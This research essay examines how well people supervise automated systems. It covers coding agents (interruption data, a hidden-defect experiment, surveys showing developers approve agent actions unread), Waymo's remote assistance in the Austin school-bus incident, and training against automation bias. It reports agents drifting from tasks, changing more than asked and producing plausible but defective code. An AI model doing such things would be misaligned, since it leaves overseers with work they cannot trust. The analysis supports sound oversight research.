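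Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that regulators should therefore not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the product, but its data show that experienced users interrupt the agent more than beginners do, which counts against the worry that they simply switch off approvals and stop looking.

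### Does interrupting more mean supervising better?

Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad action before it happens. Suppose people interrupt in 3% of turns when they approve each action and in 12% when they don't. If the agent runs freely in 20% of turns, the overall rate is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8%. If it runs freely in 40%, the rate is 6.6%, even though nobody has become more watchful. For the switch to letting the agent run freely to explain the whole rise from 5% to 9%, the two rates would have to be 1% and 21%. The switch therefore probably explains some of the rise but not all of it.

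Long-term users may also have been different from the start. If 80 of 100 new users interrupt in 4% of turns and the other 20 in 9%, the average is 5%. If only those 20 keep using the product, the average among experienced users will be 9%, even though no one has changed. Anthropic's graphs cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, about five months before publication. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day, an unusually high rate. Following the same people from their first session would remove this problem.

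Claude Code asks users to approve every action unless they change the setting, so some of the growth in automatic approval may also come from users discovering an option they would have wanted from the start. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The largest gap is that an interruption rate doesn't show whether users caught errors. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns. A user who interrupts five turns, all of them bad, catches five errors, while a user who interrupts nine turns at random catches about one. Anthropic's list of reasons shows that many interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake, and it doesn't separate beginners from experienced users. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success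 rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because the agent was improving, this doesn't show that intervening less is better, but it does show that more intervention is not a reliable sign of good supervision.

Approving every action may not be good supervision either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the actions. If this happens, an experienced user who stops using approval prompts may lose little protection, but that doesn't establish that watching the agent works well.

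### An experiment with hidden defects

Account age is also a poor guide to programming skill, since a new user may have twenty years of programming experience. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured error detection directly and compared people by both kinds of experience. The study gave 36 people, with an average age of 25, six short Python tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

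| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent defects found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Programming skill predicted who found the defects (p = 0.041), but experience with AI agents did not. Frequent users of agents were no more thorough than occasional ones. However, the groups with the least and most programming skill were very small. Beginners fixed two defects out of 12 and advanced programmers eight out of 14, so one more fix would have raised the beginners' rate from 17% to 25%. A sample this small could also miss a moderate benefit of experience with agents.

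Participants seldom suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Those who found one also spent more of that time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Records of clicks and interruptions would not capture most of this work.

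A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. They may have learned from this feedback what to look for, or just that the checks could miss defects. In ordinary work, a programmer may not learn about a silent defect for months, or ever.

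### Knowing the tool and knowing the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined subject knowledge in a much larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an experienced engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language is rated a beginner. An accountant who can't program may be rated an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

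Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests, supported that judgment. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still reached verified success. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation. Occupation itself made little difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, and others did in 26%.

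These ratings are partly circular. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user who corrects the agent is more likely to count as an expert, and the same correction may also make the session succeed. The measure of success has a more serious weakness for judging supervision, because code with a silent defect can pass its tests. A session could count as a verified success even if the user missed the kind of error Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

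Still, the two studies are reasonably consistent, since both suggest that knowing what a correct result looks like matters more than long experience with the tool. In the experiment, that knowledge was about programming. The accountant knows the accounts, so she may notice a wrong total without reading any code, but she is less likely to notice that the script also exposes a password.

### How developers divide up the work

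Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly in their jobs, 12 of them at Microsoft. Much of their supervision happened before the agent started. They limited what it could touch, wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with it and broke large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because the small pieces finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the code, and the researchers identified four rules of thumb that made this faster:

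- The agent's plan is a good guide to what it actually did.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the changes and the agent's summary will show up any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory.

These rules make sense when nobody has time to read everything, but the second misses any defect that the tests don't cover. Several of the developers said that the rule was only as good as the tests. The fourth leads people to do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, though both could have made the same mistake.

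In *The Work Behind Delegation*, released in September, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) examined how well Sheridan's five functions of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning describe the supervision of coding agents. They watched 19 developers with at least three years' experience work on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. The resulting framework has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update assets.

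Unlike in Sheridan's scheme, teaching a coding agent mostly means making corrections afterwards, because a plan in plain language already serves as its instructions. Waiting and review are also separate stages. While waiting, the developer supervises another agent, does other work or watches YouTube. Review is separate because the developer often first sees the work when it is finished. Much of what Sheridan called learning now goes into files that the agent will read next time. This may stop an error from recurring, but the developer may still not understand what went wrong.

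Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 discussion threads on Reddit from the summer of 2026. Developers described three continuing demands: keeping the agent to what they had asked for, getting code that both worked and was well written, and understanding code they hadn't written. They coped by planning in more detail, having other agents review the work, and turning repeated corrections into standing instructions or automatic checks. The researchers didn't measure whether any of this reduced errors. They had also shown the 19 developers Sheridan's framework before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what people drew.

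### What 203 developers said in 2026

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), released in November, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

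Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Actions such as deleting data or reading a secret key can cause harm that a review of the code would not reveal.

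Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who hear about incidents may rely more on watching the agent or restricting its access. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

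How much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and security explained only 2.1%. If developers had adjusted their supervision to the risk, the differences between activities would have been large.

Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. The hardest were:

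- reviewing the agent's code and working out what it did (59%)
- keeping up with changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%)
- not knowing for sure whether the result was right and nothing was missing (57%)

Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

All of these are self-reports, and some of the unread approvals may have been sensible decisions about harmless actions. The sample is also unusual because the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly to have answered carefully.

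### A mental model of a machine that keeps changing

A coding agent may change while its user is still learning where it fails, whereas a mental model of a reactor or an aircraft can stay useful for decades. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's time horizon estimate rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, although the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

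That is too little time to learn about rare errors from experience. If a user has checked n tasks and found no error of a certain kind, she can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, she needs about 300 tasks without such an error. At five tasks every working day, this takes twelve weeks, and a new model may have arrived by then. The estimate is also valid only if she would notice the error when it happened. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% often got output that was plausible but wrong.

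When an agent's model changes, a user may keep checking for a mistake it no longer makes, or trust it with a task that only the previous model handled well. She may also confuse one agent with another, as Norman's subjects did with their calculators. About three-quarters of the developers in the survey used at least three agents. 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task, so many did try to keep track of the differences.

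Some beliefs about agents remain true from one model to the next. In the summer of 2025, a developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent would start doing "random things" after half an hour or an hour. A year later, developers on Reddit were still describing agents that drifted from the task in long sessions. How soon an agent drifts may change with each release, but the general warning has held up, as has the expectation that an agent will guess to fill gaps in its instructions. A useful mental model of a coding agent may therefore consist mainly of general tendencies like these, retested whenever the model changes.

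A developer's understanding of her own program lets her recognise plausible errors, and it stays useful when the agent is replaced. But it can fade as the agent writes more of the code. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". This is a small amount of the manual practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed, but nobody has yet tested how much a developer needs to stay good at finding an agent's mistakes.

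## Robotaxi remote assistance: judging a scene without having watched it develop

A robotaxi drives itself, but when its software can't interpret a scene confidently, it sends a question to a human remote assistance agent in an office that may be a thousand miles away. The agent gets a few seconds to assess a street they may never have seen, whereas a developer checking a coding agent's work can take several minutes and often knows the program well.

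### Answering questions without driving

In remote driving, by contrast, the remote operator steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by what the car does with the operator's input. A self-driving system senses its surroundings, plans a manoeuvre and then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if her input feeds into sensing or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment she uses. Turning a steering wheel to show that an "obstacle" is only a shadow would still be assistance if the car used that input only to reclassify the shadow.

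In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistance staff. The trucking company Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, replied that it had never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

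Not everybody accepts this distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may in effect drop to a lower level of automation, one that needs a human driver, for the few tens of seconds when it requests help. The remote assistant might then count as a driver.

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests for help. This mostly removes the vigilance problem that worried Bainbridge, since nobody has to monitor a car that is driving well. But the car has to detect when it needs help, as the robots that asked for help in the tunnel experiments had to, and the agent starts with no picture of the scene.

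### Austin, January 12, 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, published preliminary facts about one such request in March, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus heading west in Austin, Texas, stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

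An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it did the same.

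Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt. The Waymo car had done better than the four vehicles that passed before it, until a person gave it the wrong answer. The car behind may have moved only because the Waymo car did, in which case the wrong answer led both vehicles to pass the bus.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

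Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for another reason. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this. It finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

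The update should have stopped cars from moving off for that reason, but it couldn't protect them from a wrong answer. It also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, but neither the recall report nor the NTSB says whether sending this question to a person was one of them.

*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 6, 2026. The agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the known violations came after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had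 no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, although a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues one.

### What the agent could have known

Very little is public about the agent in Novi. The NTSB reports the question, the answer and the agent's location, but not what the agent saw or for how long, how experienced or busy they were, or why they answered "No". They may have misread the scene, misread the question or pressed the wrong button.

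The design of the job makes some mistakes more likely. Someone on the pavement would have seen the bus pull up, switch on its lights and extend its stop arms. An agent who joins when the question arrives has missed all that and has to work out whether the signals are active. Strobing lights are also dark part of the time, so a quick look can catch them between flashes, though the stop arms should have been easier to see.

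Other traffic could also have misled the agent. Cars moving freely past a bus are normally good evidence that its signals are off. If the agent saw any go by, this may have seemed to confirm that the Waymo car was being too cautious.

The wording of the question also leaves room for error, because "no" is the right answer both when the vehicle isn't a school bus and when it is a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown which part the agent got wrong, and would have made her look for the bus and the signals in turn.

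The agent reports only what is there, and the car decides what to do about it. An agent who doesn't know that answering "No" will send the car past the bus has less reason to check the scene again, so she needs a mental model of the car as well as of the street.

Brian Mehler showed at Three Mile Island that arriving late isn't always a handicap, but he had about half an hour and could question the crew. Waymo told Markey that the average time from question to answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

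### Can the car reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim.

The companies' claim is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. The car could check that advice with its own sensors. It has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its sensor data were inconclusive. Shi and colleagues point out that advice can even weaken a car's protection against collisions, since a car told that an area is drivable may disregard an object it had detected there. They think the assistant should keep watching in such cases. In Austin, the car could presumably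 still have braked for a child it detected, but it no longer had the protection of being stopped.

A single "No" can be unsafe to act on even when it comes from a reliable agent. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a school bus's signals are active, and asks an agent whether they are. If agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100, a "No" divides the odds by 99, from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 99, leaving a chance of about 8%. Suppose also that passing a bus with active signals carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of hitting a child, that society values this harm at $10 million, and that a needless wait costs $1. Passing when the signals are active then costs $1,000 on average, so the car should go only if the chance that they are active is below about 0.1%.

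A "No" from a second agent would lower the chance to 0.09%, which is just low enough. But the chance falls that far only if the two agents make mistakes independently, and they would be looking at the same video. The car could instead wait and keep watching the bus, which will eventually pull in its stop arms.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly 43 cars per agent. The ratio has probably changed since, because a later NHTSA recall report lists 3,791 cars by April.

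The agents do not each watch 43 cars, which would be far too many for one person. Each request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question, who then returns to a shared pool. An agent's workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes. Waymo's 400,000 paid trips a week come to about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If every trip produced one 20-second request, an agent would be busy for 11 minutes in the hour. With the same number of cars per agent, five such requests per trip would keep the agent busy for 57 minutes and leave almost no slack.

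Nobody outside the companies can say which case is closer to the truth, because all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen and the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Empty cars also send requests, as the one in Austin did. Agents can take only the requests they are certified for, so far fewer than 70 may be able to answer a particular question.

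Averages also don't show when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation and wait for it before going. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and that answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

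Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Still, a queue can form quickly. If 800 cars each send a 20-second question at once, 70 agents need nearly four minutes to answer them all.

A surge of questions from cars at dark traffic signals resembles an alarm flood in a control room, and Waymo's remedy is similar to grouping alarms. Staff can now mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces the number of questions. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert.

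### The dispute over driving licences

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Markey's report calls this an unprecedented safety risk. It argues that a foreign licence can't replace a US one because road rules differ, and that agents influence how the cars behave even if they never steer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on legislation. The US has no federal standards for the job, whereas Germany regulates remote operation, including operators' qualifications.

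The companies' replies to Markey describe different ideas of who is suitable:

| Company | Driving licence | Other experience or training |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | At least five years' driving history; some agents used to operate its vehicles |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | Prefers people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | Five years' clean record; a certification test for each type of request |
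| Zoox | Valid licence required; all staff in the US | Extra training when its tools change or its service area grows |

Waymo replies that its overseas agents learn the road rules of the places where its cars drive, must speak good English and retrain every six months. It also keeps the most complex work in the US. A separate Event Response Team of its most senior agents handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

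On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road between queuing cars. The child suffered minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had to understand an unfolding event and deal with other people, which is much closer to supervision than answering yes-or-no questions.

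Giving complex work to senior people is sensible, but a wrong answer to even a simple question, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, can send a car towards children. Waymo has not said which level of certification that question required. If it sorts requests only by difficulty, it should also consider the consequences of a wrong answer.

The Austin incident is weak evidence for Markey's objection. In his report, he asks whether the agent held a US licence, but the agent was in Michigan, and the rule he objects to applies to staff overseas. He also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. The extra tenth of a second could matter in remote driving, but delay would hardly matter for a question about a parked bus unless the connection was much worse than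 usual.

This doesn't show that Waymo's policy is safe, because one error in Michigan is not evidence of the error rate in the Philippines. An outside audit of training and procedures confirmed in 2025 that Waymo follows the industry's best practice for remote assistance, but Waymo's account of the audit gives no error rates for either group.

### Driving, local rules or the car's own habits

Knowing Texas law would not have changed the right answer in Austin, because the car's question was about the scene, not the law. Local rules matter more when an agent suggests a path, such as one around a lorry blocking a lane. Familiarity with American roads could still help with the bus question, since an agent who has often stopped for school buses knows where to look for the stop arms.

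Years of driving should help an agent read a scene quickly, but they don't guarantee care. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, presumably with licensed drivers who had a better view than any camera gives. An agent with a licence once met a minimum standard in a driver's seat, but the driving test didn't cover interpreting an unfamiliar street on a screen within seconds.

Knowledge of the car's typical errors might help in a different way. An agent who knew that Waymo's cars had been driving past school buses that autumn would have had good reason to take extra care over any question about a school bus. If she also knew which scenes confuse the software, she could guess what had prompted the question. Waymo's training includes lectures on what its system can do and practice on recordings of real events. Aurora's former vehicle operators may have an advantage, because they could have been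 inside the truck when the software made mistakes.

The studies of doctors and programmers suggest that an agent first needs to be good at recognising what is in front of her, however well she knows the machine. Remote assistance should give her plenty of practice at this. An agent who answers 100 questions a shift for 200 shifts a year will see 20,000 cases, while a Patriot crew may never see a real missile. But she returns to the pool as soon as the car moves on, so she often won't learn whether she was right unless somebody tells her. Waymo checks a sample of answers and discusses them with agents in monthly coaching sessions. It also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives clear feedback on the mistakes it finds but may discourage agents from reporting others.

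Waymo could settle much of the licence dispute by showing agents in the US and the Philippines the same clips from recordings it already has. It would use clips whose correct answers are known, including plenty of school buses seen from awkward angles. If one group got 1% wrong and the other 2%, Waymo would need about 2,300 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat more if a few agents made most of the mistakes. With 35 agents in each group and 20 seconds a clip, each agent would need about 22 minutes.

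## Training experiments: practising failure before it happens

Waymo can train its remote agents on recordings of real events, but many operators see too few failures to learn from them, so training has to supply the failures. Most experiments on how to do this used simulators, and several relied on students or other people recruited on a campus, so their results may not hold for working operators.

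### Teaching how the system works

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested the value of a mental model using a small panel of switches, buttons and lamps. They recruited 40 people on a university campus and taught them ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The goal was to make one lamp flash, or to recognise that it couldn't flash.

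Half of the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned that the panel fired a "phaser bank" on the Starship Enterprise. They studied a diagram in which power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and from either accumulator to the phasers.

People who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in an average of 194 seconds, compared with 270 for the rote group. They also used a correct procedure in 80% of later test trials, against 67%. A week after training, the gap had narrowed to 78% against 71%.

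The diagram also let people skip useless steps. If the booster's lamp stayed dark, no power could reach the phasers, so trying to fire them was pointless. In one such malfunction a week later, the diagram group skipped those steps 72% of the time and the rote group 32%.

Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, or 76 seconds each. At that rate, the time saved would equal the time spent learning after about 15 procedures. An industrial plant has many more procedures than that, but its diagram also takes longer to learn.

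Understanding the device made one kind of error more common. The diagram group gave up without pressing the firing button about 49 times, compared with 15 for the rote group. They had wrongly concluded that the phasers couldn't fire. An operator who reasons like this might abandon a backup pump that would have worked, when trying it would have done no harm.

In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves. In the first round, students without the diagram tried an average of 23 actions per malfunction, while those with it tried nine. By the last round, both groups needed about eight, so students without the diagram had caught up through trial and error. An operator facing a real failure may not have the chance to learn through repeated attempts.

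Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then examined which part of the explanation had helped. He gave 30 students different combinations of the Star Trek story and a description of which control was on which power path.

| What students learned | Actions tried per situation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24.3 |
| Story and invented physics only | 17.7 |
| Power paths and controls only | 6.3 |
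| Story, power paths and controls | 6.3 |

The physics lesson covered matter, antimatter and the storage of energy in rings. Students had to pass a test on it, but the lesson made no significant difference. Knowing how the controls were connected to the parts did help, because students could use this to work out what to do. For the chemical vessel, the equivalent would be knowing that the controller opens the cooling valve further when the pipe clogs, while the equations of heat transfer would be closer to the physics lesson.

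Morris (1983), in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, got a similar result with PLANT, a simulated production process. She gave all participants minimal instructions, then taught some the principles behind the process, some the operating procedures, and some both. A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things. But they produced about the same amount and diagnosed unfamiliar failures equally well, though people who had learned the procedures kept the process steadier. Morris and Rouse (1985) later published the experiment in a journal as *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*.

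This appears to conflict with Bainbridge's argument that operators can devise successful strategies for unusual situations only if they know the process well. Both could be right if Morris's participants had the knowledge but didn't use it. Mehler had the same trouble with the rule against "going solid" at Three Mile Island. Morris recommended helping operators use what they know.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list four ways of teaching people to find faults: theory, practice on faults, guidance in using knowledge of the system, and guidance in using rules. The third differs from the first, so a course that covers only theory may leave it out. An instructor can provide it by asking the operator to predict how each reading will change if a given valve sticks, then showing her what happens.

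System knowledge may also help more when training is longer. In *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007), two groups trained for six hours on a simulated life support system. One group's training emphasised how the system worked, and the other's emphasised procedures. Both groups then ran the system for three hours with familiar and unfamiliar faults, and with loud noise in the middle hour. Later researchers cite this experiment to support teaching system knowledge as preparation for novel situations. In an exploratory experiment with simulated space station systems, people who learned the systems as a whole also seemed to cope better with new tasks than people who learned them part by part.

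### Meeting the machine's mistakes in training

An automated aid in a control room may sound an alarm when something fails and suggest what the fault is. The operator can therefore make two kinds of mistake, both forms of automation bias. She can miss a fault because no alarm sounded (an omission error), or she can act on a wrong diagnosis from the aid (a commission error).

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 participants run a simulated process with such an aid. During training, some of them experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others only heard that it might fail. The results differed by type of mistake:

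| Behaviour in the test | Effect of having experienced missed faults |
|---|---|
| Checking for faults when no alarm sounds | Improved |
| Omission errors | Fewer |
| Checking the aid's diagnoses | No change |
| Commission errors | No change |

So experiencing a failure did more than hearing about it, but only for the kind of failure people had experienced.

Another experiment suggests that this kind of training can backfire. Researchers trained each participant with an aid that was reliable, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone spent three hours with an aid that made both kinds of mistake. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

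Suppose an aid misses four of ten faults in training but correctly diagnoses the other six. A trainee learns that the aid sometimes misses faults but never misdiagnoses them. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that its next diagnosis is right is (6 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 88%. Her understanding of the training aid is accurate, but applying it to an aid that fails differently is bad transfer.

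The three kinds of training left people with different levels of trust in the aid, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test. An instructor who measures only trust at the end of a course could therefore be measuring something that won't last through the first shift, and could miss a more lasting tendency to accept wrong diagnoses.

A few failures may be enough to change how people use an automated aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which an aid's failures affected operators more strongly than its successes did. This is useful for training, because an instructor can't spend hundreds of hours on failures.

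The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. It also reports that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The conclusion about training seems too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", since Bahner and colleagues did reduce omission errors. The finding about practice is less surprising, because people who practise with an aid that works have no reason to check it.

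According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An operator who practises failures with no other tasks may seem more vigilant than she would be when busy.

People who supervise AI may also need to experience failures in training, since a general AI literacy course didn't protect physicians from wrong suggestions. But in the programming experiment with hidden defects, the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. If operators are similar, one dramatic failure at the annual course won't keep them checking all year.

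### Practising without knowing what comes next

Airline pilots usually know what is coming in their simulator checks, because regulations call for standard scenarios. Landman and her colleagues point to research suggesting that skills learned this way are "brittle", meaning they work in the test but may fail in a real emergency. The Army board that criticised Patriot crews' "rote drills" had a similar worry.

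Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested the alternative on two groups of airline pilots, 20 in total, who averaged more than 8,000 flight hours. The pilots flew 14 short practice runs in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. In each run, either an engine or the rudder failed. The practice took about 30 minutes in both groups.

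Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and practised the same ones repeatedly. Before each new kind of run, the other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and they found out afterwards what it was. The researchers also varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure for this second group, and mixed the types of failure. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor watching might well have judged their training less effective.

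In the main test, all the pilots flew a circuit from a new airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both.

With one engine pulling much harder than the other, the aircraft tended to turn and roll, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces could no longer counteract this. A pilot could avoid this by landing fast, so that the controls stayed effective, or by descending steeply with little throttle. Adding power when the aircraft began to roll made things worse, and three pilots in the predictable group did that.

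| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| How easy the problem was to understand (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Four of the pilots whose practice was predictable lost control in flight, despite thousands of hours in other aircraft. Half an hour of practice in a different order apparently made a large difference.

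The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because there were so few pilots. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100% after unpredictable practice, and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice. Assignment wasn't completely random, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with more light-aircraft experience to balance the groups. But they moved all three into the predictable group, which should have improved that group's results.

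In the main test, the pilots whose practice had been unpredictable were not clearly faster at naming the failures, but they flew the aircraft better afterwards. They did not do significantly better in a separate test where the airspeed indicator gradually went wrong, a failure neither group had practised. This suggests that they had learned how uneven thrust, speed and controls affect one another, rather than how to handle surprises in general, so a training programme still has to choose the right principles to practise.

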